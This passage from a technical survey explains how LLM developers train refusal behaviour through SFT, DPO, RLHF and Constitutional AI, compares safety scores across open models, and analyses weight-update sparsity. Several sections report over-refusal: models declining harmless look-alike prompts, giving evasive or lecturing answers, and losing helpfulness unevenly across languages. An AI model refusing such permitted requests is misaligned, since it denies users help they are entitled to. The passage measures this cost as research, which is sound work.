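The RLHF objective and the DPO loss make some answers more probable than others but have no specific term for safety, so a model learns to decline harmful requests only if its training favours declining. Developers encourage this by adding example refusals to the SFT data, building preference pairs in which the safer answer is preferred, training a separate reward model for safety, or having another language model judge answers against written principles. A released model may combine several of these methods.

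### Two prompts through the stages

XSTest is a test set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) illustrates it with the question "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program but resembles "How do I kill my neighbour?"

Two questions can both contain the word "kill" when one is harmful and the other asks for a harmless command. A base model may continue either with more questions. For SFT, the developer writes a refusal as the answer to the harmful question and a working command as the answer to the harmless one. Training raises the probability of the refusal as it would for any other answer. If the data contained only the harmful example, the model could lower its loss just as well by refusing every prompt with "kill" in it. The harmless example rules out that shortcut. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports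 that contrasting prompts like these helped to stop the model refusing safe requests. General instruction data matter for the same reason. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes safety training in many languages, notes that without such data its safety set would have paired short task requests almost only with refusals.

In DPO, the refusal is the chosen answer for the neighbour question and the rejected answer for the Python question. To build the harmful pairs, *How I Aligned Your Model* sampled three answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself and kept the prompt only if they included both a refusal and an unsafe answer. This filter removes prompts that the model always refuses. It also excludes pairs of two refusals, which lowered refusal rates in experiments by Razin and colleagues. In one set of runs, adding DPO after SFT cut one of four failure rates from 6.8%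 to 2.6%. Two others were already below 1% and hardly changed.

RLHF would need a reward model that scores the refusal higher for the first prompt and the command higher for the second. RLVR usually involves neither prompt, because a program can check a sum or count the paragraphs in an answer but can't easily check whether a refusal was warranted.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness as separate goals

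OpenAI prioritised helpfulness when it collected InstructGPT's training data. Anthropic collected data for both helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the source of the HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that gave two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the better reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which counted as the rejected one. The first round yielded about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

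A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind, because people tend to reject refusals when they want help and prefer them when they are testing for harm. A reward model trained on both could learn when to apply each standard. But workers testing for harm had marked the worse reply, so the data contained few examples of good responses to harmful requests, and the trained models were often evasive.

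In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgements. They gave about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, most of them machine-written, to a model trained only to be helpful. The model answered each prompt, criticised its answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote it. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones, produced the SFT checkpoint. This checkpoint then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

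Crowdworkers rated the resulting model more harmless than earlier RLHF models of similar helpfulness, and it more often explained its objections instead of evading the question. When trained too long, it lectured users and added stock phrases of reassurance.

Meta kept human labels for Llama 2 but trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports about 1.4 million comparisons from Meta's own annotators. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the safety score if the prompt came from the safety set or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Invented scores for the two example prompts illustrate this rule without its final rescaling step.

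| Prompt and answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, instructions | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Neighbour, refusal | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Python, command | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Python, refusal | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The rule picks the right answer both times, provided only the neighbour question is in the safety set. If the Python question were also in the set, the safety scores would apply and the refusal would outscore the answer, 0.98 to 0.90.

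Meta measured this side effect by training on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and increasing amounts of safety data, up to about 100,000 examples. Helpfulness held steady and the worst safety failures became rarer. However, the false refusal rate rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts written to look risky. On ordinary prompts it never exceeded 0.05%, so a test on typical requests would not have revealed the problem.

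### What the open recipes put in each stage

Lambert describes SFT as teaching format and basic instruction-following, preference training as mostly teaching style, and RLVR as improving performance on tasks with checkable answers. Safety has no separate stage, and in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, whose data are public, the models learn safety behaviour mainly through SFT.

Both families draw their safety prompts from the same three datasets. CoCoNot covers requests that a model should not simply carry out, including unsafe, incomplete and unanswerable ones. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain direct requests and adversarial ones that disguise their purpose. These datasets supplied 110,983 of Tülu 3's 939,344 SFT prompts, about 12%.

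Tülu 3 reports that removing the safety data from SFT lowered the 8-billion-weight model's average on six safety tests from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills barely changed. A model trained from a Llama 3 base of the same size on the RLHFlow project's public SFT collection scored only 43.5. The rest of the Tülu 3 mix evidently taught some safety too. GPT-4 or GPT-4o wrote many of its answers, and the model may have learned to refuse from them.

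The preference data had less to do with safety, even though many of its prompts came from the safety sets. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Because GPT-4o did not rate harmlessness, a refusal to help kill a neighbour could lose marks for not following instructions, with nothing designed to offset the loss.

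| Model | Safety after SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

The safety score fell during DPO in three of the four instruct models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Allen Institute model family, reports similar drops, from 94.3 to 90.3 at 13 billion weights and from 93.2 to 89.9 at 1 billion. These averages include tests on harmless prompts, so part of a drop could come from the model refusing more of those prompts, as well as from harmful answers.

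In Olmo 3's Instruct DPO data, 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts came from the three safety sets. Many of the preference pairs came from delta learning, which always prefers the larger model's answer to the smaller model's. If the larger model complied with a harmful request and the smaller one refused, the compliant answer would be labelled as preferred. Training on these pairs therefore teaches safety only to the extent that the larger model handles such prompts better than the smaller one.

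The Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, start with much lower safety scores, although their SFT data contain the same kinds of safety prompts. DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers to Think's safety prompts, so the low scores may come from R1. A 32-billion-weight model distilled from R1 scored 63.6 on the same tests, close to the Think SFT checkpoint's 64.8. Reasoning itself may also lower the score, since Qwen 3 32B scored 81.6 with reasoning off and 69.0 with it on.

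Safety data can also reduce a model's abilities, though not consistently. Ettinger and colleagues tested additions to a base mix of 100,000 SFT examples. Adding safety data to the instruct recipe lowered the average score from 29.0 to 27.0, largely because a coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding it to the Think recipe raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9.

### Reinforcement learning as the last stage

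For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues extended RLVR to tasks that a program can't verify. Mathematics answers score 1 if they match the known result and 0 otherwise. Code is rewarded for passing tests, and answers to instruction-following prompts score 1 only if they meet every stated constraint. For general chat, Qwen 3 32B scores each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. Chat prompts make up about 20% of the Think reinforcement learning set and 29% of the Instruct set, and no safety dataset is listed for either.

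The algorithm is a variant of GRPO that, like many RLVR runs, leaves out the drift penalty. The code discards any prompt whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, since every advantage is then zero. Starting RLVR from the DPO checkpoint worked better than starting from the SFT checkpoint. The 7-billion-weight Think model averaged 74.1 on a group of tests with DPO and 71.9 without it.

Safety improved during a training stage with no listed safety data. The team continued the 32-billion-weight Think run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, a much larger gain than DPO had produced. The chat judge may have rewarded sensible refusals, since some of the chat prompts came from real users' conversations. Stricter instruction-following or cleaner final answers could also have raised the score.

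### Recipes behind other releases

Large developers disclose their training stages more readily than their safety data. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation, in which the model learns to match a larger instruct model's token probabilities, followed by reinforcement learning. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages for the larger models: SFT on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, SFT that combines reasoning and direct answers, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. Smaller Qwen 3 models learn mostly by distillation from the larger ones. Yoon and colleagues note that the safety training data for both families is not public.

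The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published more about safety. DeepSeek's paper on R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts, each with an answer labelled safe or unsafe, rather than on pairs of answers. *Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes a loop in which one model writes increasingly devious harmful prompts, the model under training answers them, and a third model judges whether the answers comply.

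| Model | Stages in order | DPO or RL | Disclosed safety data | Base download | SFT download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | SFT, then rounds of RLHF | RL | Method and sizes, but not the data | Yes | No |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Both | 110,983 SFT prompts; 63,695 listed for DPO | Yes | Yes |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Both | Drawn from Tülu 3's SFT sources | Yes | Yes |
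| Olmo 3 Think 7B | SFT, DPO, RL | Both | 89,642 SFT prompts; 11,881 for DPO | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO, RL | Both | 110,295 Instruct SFT prompts; 26,671 for DPO | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | Distillation, RL | RL | Not public | Yes | No |
| Qwen 3 32B | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | RL | Not public | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | RL | 106,000 labelled answers described | Yes | No |
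| Kimi K2 Instruct | SFT, RL | RL | Method described | Yes | No |

Outsiders can therefore examine the preference-stage difference mainly in the Allen Institute's models. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, started from two of the institute's published Olmo 3 Instruct checkpoints, running DPO on the SFT checkpoint and, separately, GRPO on the DPO checkpoint.

### What the label "instruct" covers

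Models labelled "instruct" can differ widely in safety, even when they share a base. Among four built on Llama 3.1 70B, Nous Hermes 3 scored 57.9 on the Tülu 3 safety tests, Nvidia's Nemotron version 69.0, Meta's own instruct model 76.5 and Tülu 3 88.3. Nvidia started from Meta's instruct model rather than the base, so the difference between Nemotron's weights and the base weights reflects both companies' training. After Nvidia's training, the safety score was 7.5 points lower than that of Meta's model.

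Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT began from the Olmo 3 Think SFT checkpoint because this improved the results. In a test on an intermediate 7-billion-weight model, the average score rose from 44.5 to 47.8, and the instruct model's answers stayed short, with no written reasoning. The difference between the Olmo 3 Instruct and base weights therefore includes the effects of two rounds of SFT, each with its own safety answers.

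The Think SFT checkpoint is also a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates. Here, merging does little to complicate the subtraction, since both runs began from the same weights. If W₀ is the base and W₁ and W₂ are the two results, then

a·W₁ + (1 − a)·W₂ − W₀ = a·(W₁ − W₀) + (1 − a)·(W₂ − W₀)

where a is the weight on the first run. The difference for the merged model is the same weighted average of the two separate differences. It no longer corresponds to any single training run, though.

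Recipes also vary between sizes of the same model. OLMo 2 13B was given two extra rounds of RLVR because its mathematics scores were lower than an earlier version's. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, reports that the 7B and 13B models were trained on one SFT mix and the 1B and 32B models on a smaller one. For the smaller mix, the team removed prompts that mentioned a date cutoff, which had led models to invent a cutoff and begin answers with "As an AI language model". A comparison of weight differences across sizes would reflect these changes as well as the effect of size.

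Models from different developers can share their safety training. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) trains its own base model with two epochs of SFT on the Tülu 3 mix and one epoch of DPO on the Tülu 3 preference pairs. If two such models have similar weight changes, the shared data could be the reason.

### Instructions and refusals in the base model

During midtraining, Olmo 3's base model had already trained on about 6.1 billion tokens of instruction data and 8.3 billion tokens of worked reasoning. About 5 billion of the instruction tokens come from FLAN, a collection of public language tasks that OpenAI used as a comparison for InstructGPT. Another 1.1 billion come from the Tülu 3 SFT data, including examples that the Tülu 3 team created but left out of its final mix.

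Nearly 12% of the prompts in the final Tülu 3 mix are safety prompts. Unless the Olmo team removed them, the Olmo 3 base model was trained on thousands of refusals before its first official SFT step. The team stripped the chat template's marker tokens and separated the messages with blank lines, so the base model was trained on this material as ordinary text. The difference between the base and instruct weights may therefore contain only part of what Olmo 3 learned about refusing. OLMo 2's base model was also trained on FLAN. For closed recipes, outsiders can't tell how much of this kind of data was used to train the base model.

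### Over-refusal and its uneven cost

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request. Yoon and colleagues also count subtler losses, such as missing practical detail. They compared four released models with copies edited to remove refusal, using harmless but unsafe-looking prompts in English and five other languages. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" is the edited copy's win rate, so 50% would mean the two were equally helpful.

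For Gemma 3, the penalty from refusal behaviour was about 17% in English and averaged 37% in the other languages. For Qwen2.5, it was 28% and 39%. Llama 3.3 showed almost no gap between English and the other languages on average, and Qwen 3's penalty was highest in English. Overall, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 still beat their copies edited to remove refusal in every language tested, but by less outside English. The editing may have slightly damaged the copies, which would make the penalty look smaller than it is. The language gap seems tied to prompts that look unsafe. On ordinary requests, it shrank from 19 points to 6 for Gemma 3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5.

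Outright refusals explain only part of the gap. On 100 XSTest prompts, Gemma 3 refused 15 in English and 21 in Thai, while the edited copy refused 1 and 0. In Korean, Gemma 3 refused only 11, yet the gap was 38%, compared with 21% in English. When both versions answered, the judge's preference most often depended on how practical and complete the answer was. Length also explains part of the gap, which fell by about 30% when the researchers compared only answers of similar length.

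To check that editing the weights had not created these patterns, the team trained two checkpoints from Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. The team added 20,000 more instructions of the same kind to the training data for one checkpoint, and 20,000 English safety examples from the sources used for Olmo 3 to the data for the other.

| Language | Safety cost, trained 8B pair | Safety cost, released Qwen 3 32B and edited copy |
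|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

In this experiment English speakers lost the most, the opposite of the result for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Both methods give this ordering for the Qwen 3 family, which supports using edited copies as a stand-in for models without safety training. The experiment can't confirm the larger losses outside English seen in the other two families, because the team had enough computing power to train only Qwen 3, which doesn't show them.

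In the other four languages, the safety-trained checkpoint gave the more helpful answer more often than its counterpart. Safety training alone is unlikely to explain this. The two sets of 20,000 examples also differed in language and in who wrote the answers, and the safety sources may have contained fuller answers.

Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen 3's small losses outside English to safety training that doesn't take effect there. This is plausible for the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, which was trained on safety examples only in English. It is less plausible for the released 32-billion-parameter model, which gave unsafe answers on a multilingual test of harmful requests 6.7% of the time in English and between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages, so its refusals were working in all of them.

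## How much the weights change, and where

DPO can leave most of a model's stored weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3, 81.4% of the weights stayed the same in the 8B model and 95.2% in the 70B model. SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged in the three models they checked. They call the unchanged share the update sparsity. It describes the difference between two checkpoints, and the trained model still has about as many non-zero weights as before.

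In these figures, a weight counts as unchanged if it changes by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *The Path Not Taken* that a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues also give results for a much stricter rule.

| Trained model | Method | Unchanged, within 0.00001 | Unchanged, within 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
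| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B Base | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Under the stricter rule, the share of unchanged weights falls by 28 percentage points for the PPO model and hardly changes for the GRPO model. The share is still more than half in every row.

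The changes were spread across the layers of the Tülu 3 model, with a similar share of entries changed in nearly every matrix. The exception was the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. These layers rescale the numbers passing between other layers and have few weights of their own.

### Sparse but full-rank

A change to a few entries can still affect a matrix in every direction. Suppose training adds 1 to each diagonal entry of a 4 × 4 matrix and leaves the rest alone. The difference is

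(1, 0, 0, 0)
(0, 1, 0, 0)
(0, 0, 1, 0)
(0, 0, 0, 1)

Twelve of the 16 entries are zero, so the update sparsity is 75%. But no row is a combination of the others, so the rank is 4, the highest possible. If training had added 1 to all 16 entries, the sparsity would be zero and the rank only 1.

The matrices in the DPO update to Tülu 3 8B had on average 99.8% of the maximum rank. Updates from KTO, GRPO and PRIME (a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps) had between 99.2% and 99.5%. An update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns can have full rank while changing only 4,096 entries, or 0.02% of the total, though the DPO update changed far more than that.

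Rank counts every singular value above zero, however small, so these figures don't show that all directions matter equally. Rounding the stored weights can also raise the rank. For example, a difference with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has rank 1, but if rounding changes the 1 to 0, the rank becomes 2. So the difference can be nearly full-rank even though LoRA works well at very small ranks.

### Training only the weights that change

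Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that change, which they call a subnetwork, is enough. They trained a model normally and recorded which weights had changed. They then repeated the run from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data and settings, but updated only those weights.

Freezing some of the weights evidently did not hurt performance. With DPO on Tülu 3 8B, the restricted run averaged 41.9 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge, against 40.3 for the normal run. With PRIME, it scored 72.2 on a set of mathematics problems, against 69.8.

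The team also reports that the two runs ended at nearly the same model. For DPO, 94.0% of the weights matched within 0.00001, and all of them matched within 0.0001. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the frozen weights were almost guaranteed to match. If this run left about 81% of weights unchanged, as the released model did, the 6% that differed by more than 0.00001 would be about a third of the weights that trained. The looser tolerance is also generous, because at the learning rate used, 0.0000005, a weight would typically need 200 steps in one direction to move by 0.0001.

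Finding the subnetwork this way requires a full training run first, so the method saves nothing unless other runs change the same weights. They do to some extent. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. The second run changed 60.5% of the weights that the first had changed, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. A PRIME run that used different data and a different seed from a DPO run changed 59.1% of the weights that the DPO run had changed, compared with the 23.0% expected by chance.

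### What bfloat16 rounding hides

Developers usually store checkpoints in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 7 bits for the fraction. The gap between neighbouring values is between 1/256 and 1/128 of their size, so larger numbers have wider gaps. From 0.5 to 1 the gap is 0.0039, so a weight stored as 0.5 must gain about 0.002 before it rounds up to the next value.

Adam, the standard optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so a typical step is no larger than the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.000003, common in RLVR, the stored value of 0.5 would rise only after about 650 steps in the same direction. The DPO runs above used a rate of 0.0000005, so the same rise would take about 3,900 steps.

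| Size of weight | Gain needed | Steps of 0.000003 | Steps of 0.0000005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00195 | about 650 | about 3,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | about 80 | about 490 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | about 10 | about 60 |
| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 2 | 8 |

These counts assume that every step goes in the same direction. If the directions were random, the typical distance would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, and a weight of 0.5 would need over 400,000 steps of 0.000003.

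They also assume that small steps add up, which depends on the training set-up. The optimiser usually keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a more precise format, and rounds to bfloat16 only to run or save the model. The master copy changes at every step, even when the bfloat16 value stays the same. Without a master copy, the program rounds each step away, and the weight remains at 0.5 however long training lasts. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) warns that developers can train without a master copy by accident. There is none if they load a model in bfloat16 and also switch on the training program's bfloat16 option, which is a common combination.

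Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights changed at each training step. They trained five models with GRPO, the largest with 7 billion weights, at a learning rate of 0.000003. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. From the sizes of the weights alone, they estimated that 95% to 98% would stay the same. The runs lasted 400 steps, too few for updates of about 0.000003 to raise a weight of 0.5 to the next bfloat16 value. A much higher learning rate would change more of the bfloat16 values, but training became unstable above about 0.000005.

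This explanation also fits the normalisation layers. Their weights are often close to 1, much larger than a typical matrix entry, so they need a larger update to change the stored value.

The most direct way to test whether the sparsity of weight changes comes from the number format is to change the format. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in float32 and got models that performed identically, with no sparsity in the weight changes. They also found full-rank updates with every method they tried, including SFT. In their experiments, neither sparsity in float32 nor rank distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised training.

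### The dispute over the cause

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparse weight changes mainly to training on answers the model was already likely to give, which they argue require little change. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same, so training with the supervised loss doesn't always change most of the weights. DPO without earlier SFT on similar data left only about 7% unchanged.

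The drift penalty and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, don't explain why so many weights stay unchanged. A GRPO run with both left 69.8% of weights unchanged, and one without them left 68.8%. Longer training doesn't necessarily change most of the weights either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model for over 8,000 steps with no SFT, still had 86.0% of its weights unchanged. In a PRIME run, the unchanged share fell at first and then levelled off near 80%.

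Zhu and colleagues see the sparsity as a by-product of a consistent bias in where reinforcement learning changes a given model. In their account, learning from the model's own answers keeps each policy update small, and the structure of the pretrained matrices determines which weights absorb that update. Bfloat16 then hides the smallest changes, so a dense but uneven update looks sparse. Their training program accumulated updates in float32, so small steps could add up, and they argue that rounding alone can't explain which weights changed.

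One study compared the stored bits of weights before and after training and found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged across 12 models, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in three SFT models. Raising the learning rate greatly reduced the share of unchanged weights. The study also compared five models that different groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, using different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

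The changes also tended to avoid what the team calls principal weights, the largest entries in an approximation of the matrix built from its leading singular directions. They fell on small weights more often than chance would predict. The team also rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's output. The overlap between runs then dropped to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others.

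Rounding alone would produce much of this pattern, even without any bias in training. Small weights cross a rounding boundary sooner, so two unrelated runs would both show visible changes mostly at the same small weights. Rotating a layer changes which entries are small, and reordering it moves them, so either rounding or a training bias could explain the drop in overlap. The stripes are harder to explain by rounding, unless whole rows happen to contain small weights.

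Comparing float32 master copies from several runs would test the proposed bias better, but developers rarely publish these copies. Rounding is already well established as the reason so many stored differences are exactly zero. The type of data and the learning rate affect how many weights move far enough to change their stored values. In the PRIME run, about 8% of the weights visibly changed and then returned to their starting values, as one would expect if many updates push in conflicting directions.

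### Later measurements on DPO

Zhu and colleagues report sparsity percentages only for RLVR and SFT. They also examined one DPO model and one SimPO model, both trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct, to see where the weights changed and how training affected the singular values. In both, as in the RLVR models, the leading singular directions barely rotated and the changes avoided principal weights.

*What a Weight Update Buys* counts the weights whose stored values are identical before and after DPO. They made up 48% of the weights in OLMo 2 1B and 67% in Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Across a group of DPO and reinforcement learning models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the share of unchanged weights ranged from 26% to 79%. The paper's explanation is that storing weights in bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about half the gap between neighbouring values.

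There may also be a cause specific to DPO. Sasaki and Sato (2026) note in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO gradient subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen answer's. If the answers are "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon", the first three words contribute equally to both gradients and cancel out, so only the last word changes the weights. Across five models with 124 million to 9 billion weights, more than 90% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for the supervised gradient on the chosen answer alone.

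DPO also gives each pair less weight once the model ranks it correctly. After three passes through 1,000 pairs, the most influential tenth accounted for 52% of the total weight for Llama 3 8B and 44% for Mistral 7B. On this account, the final update combines a few sparse gradients.

These measurements concern gradients, and a small gradient doesn't always mean a small change. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so a weight with tiny but consistent gradients can move as fast as any other. Sasaki and Sato's theorem also assumes, rather than proves, that gradients are sparse. They expect the cancellation to weaken when two answers have little text in common. Olmo 3's DPO pairs often contain answers from two models of very different sizes, and those answers probably diverge early, yet two thirds of its stored differences were zero. Cancellation may add to the sparsity of DPO, but rounding can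 produce much of it on its own.

Rounding can also affect DPO during training. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights by SFT and DPO, and measured how the best learning rate changed as they unfroze more of the network's blocks (groups of layers). With a float32 master copy of the weights, the best rate was inversely proportional to the number of trainable blocks, so going from one block to 16 would mean dividing the rate by 16. Without the master copy, the best rate fell only with the square root of the number of blocks, so the same change would mean dividing it by 4.

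Their explanation is that, without a master copy, halving the learning rate halves the size of each step and roughly halves the number of weights that change, so progress per step falls to about a quarter. They measured this directly in supervised training, and the DPO runs followed the same pattern. Two developers using the same DPO data and learning rate could therefore get different models if only one kept a master copy.

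### Weight changes and changes in behaviour

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. Tülu 3 70B's score on its safety tests fell by 5.4 points during a DPO stage that left 87.6% of its stored weights unchanged.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, some with SFT and others with GRPO and no drift penalty. They then tested older skills on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO had kept much more of their earlier ability.

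What best predicted forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one on prompts from the new task:

KL( π₀ ‖ π )

Here π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one. The divergence takes them in the reverse of the order used in the RLHF drift penalty, so it averages over answers that the starting model would give and is large if training has made those answers much less likely. In an image-classification experiment small enough for models to be trained to completion many times, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the total size of the weight changes and 58% for each of two more refined measures of weight change. Among the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

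The team then checked whether reinforcement learning has some other advantage. For the image task, they worked out which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence and used those for supervised training. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seems to protect old skills because it samples from the model's own answers, so it tends to end up close to the starting model. SFT moves towards whatever answers the dataset contains, which may be far away.

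The sparsity of DPO's stored weight changes does not establish that it shares this advantage. The team did not test DPO, but in its tests SimPO, another offline method, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. DPO with on-policy pairs and a large β might do better, because SimPO's rejected answers came from another model and SimPO has no reference policy to constrain it. A developer with both checkpoints and a set of prompts can measure the divergence directly instead of inferring it from the weights.

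### Comparing the SFT and preference-stage differences

Where DPO did not change a stored weight, the difference between the base and DPO checkpoints comes entirely from SFT. By the stricter count, this is true of 76% of the weights in Tülu 3 8B and 88% in the 70B model. The base-to-instruct difference is therefore dense mainly because of SFT, and studying it may reveal little about preference training. The difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints isolates the effect of DPO, but in downloaded checkpoints any change too small to survive rounding is lost. Models without an SFT stage are an exception. The difference between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base, for example, is sparse.

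Rounding can also distort results when researchers edit a weight difference. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) took the weight change that GRPO had made to Qwen3-0.6B, subtracted one component in float32, and rounded the result to bfloat16. The model's accuracy fell almost to its level before training, which made the rest of the change look useless. With the rounding handled properly, the rest added 8 to 12 points on top of the removed component.

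For example, suppose training raised nine weights by 1 unit each and left a tenth weight unchanged. The direction to remove has an entry of 1 at each of the nine weights and an entry of 3 at the tenth. Subtracting the part of the change that lies along this direction leaves +0.5 at each of the nine weights and −1.5 at the tenth. These changes cancel along the removed direction, since 9 × 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 and 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. If storage loses every change smaller than 1 unit, only the −1.5 remains, and the model has moved backwards along a direction in which the edit was meant to leave no change. The experiment used RLVR, but DPO weight differences also contain many small changes, so they carry the same risk.

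### Output layers in Gemma and Qwen

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) compared the output layers of base and instruct checkpoints. This layer scores every possible next token. Miyashita broke it into singular directions and listed the 20 tokens whose scores each direction raises most.

In Gemma 2 2B, the 30 leading directions favoured the same tokens before and after post-training. A score for token similarity within each group changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, several directions favoured brackets and punctuation in the base model but words in Turkish, Korean and English in the instruct model. Miyashita attributes the change to RLHF, but comparing base and instruct checkpoints can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT.

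The contrast may also exaggerate how differently the two layers changed. When two singular values are close together, a slight change to the matrix can mix their directions. Qwen's second to twentieth singular values lie between 22.9 and 14.3, an average gap of about 0.5, while Gemma's run from 107 to 32, an average gap of about 4. The same small change could therefore mix Qwen's directions and leave Gemma's apparently unchanged. Subtracting the two matrices would show how much the weights themselves changed.

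Some directions in Qwen favoured words that Miyashita judged ethically inappropriate to publish. These directions were present in both the base and instruct models, so post-training had not removed them. Their presence doesn't show how often the instruct model produces such words, because the words' scores also depend on the hidden states computed by earlier layers.

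## What the changed weights do inside the network

Alignment training could reduce harmful output by removing the mechanisms that produce it, or by leaving them in place and bypassing them. If the mechanisms remain, the behaviour could return when something disrupts the bypass. Researchers have examined this question most closely for toxic language, using models small enough to compare neuron by neuron.

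### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. For each token the network keeps a list of 1,024 numbers, the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it activates, and a value vector v, which it then adds to the hidden state x:

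MLP(x) = Σ m_i · v_i, where m_i = f(k_i · x)

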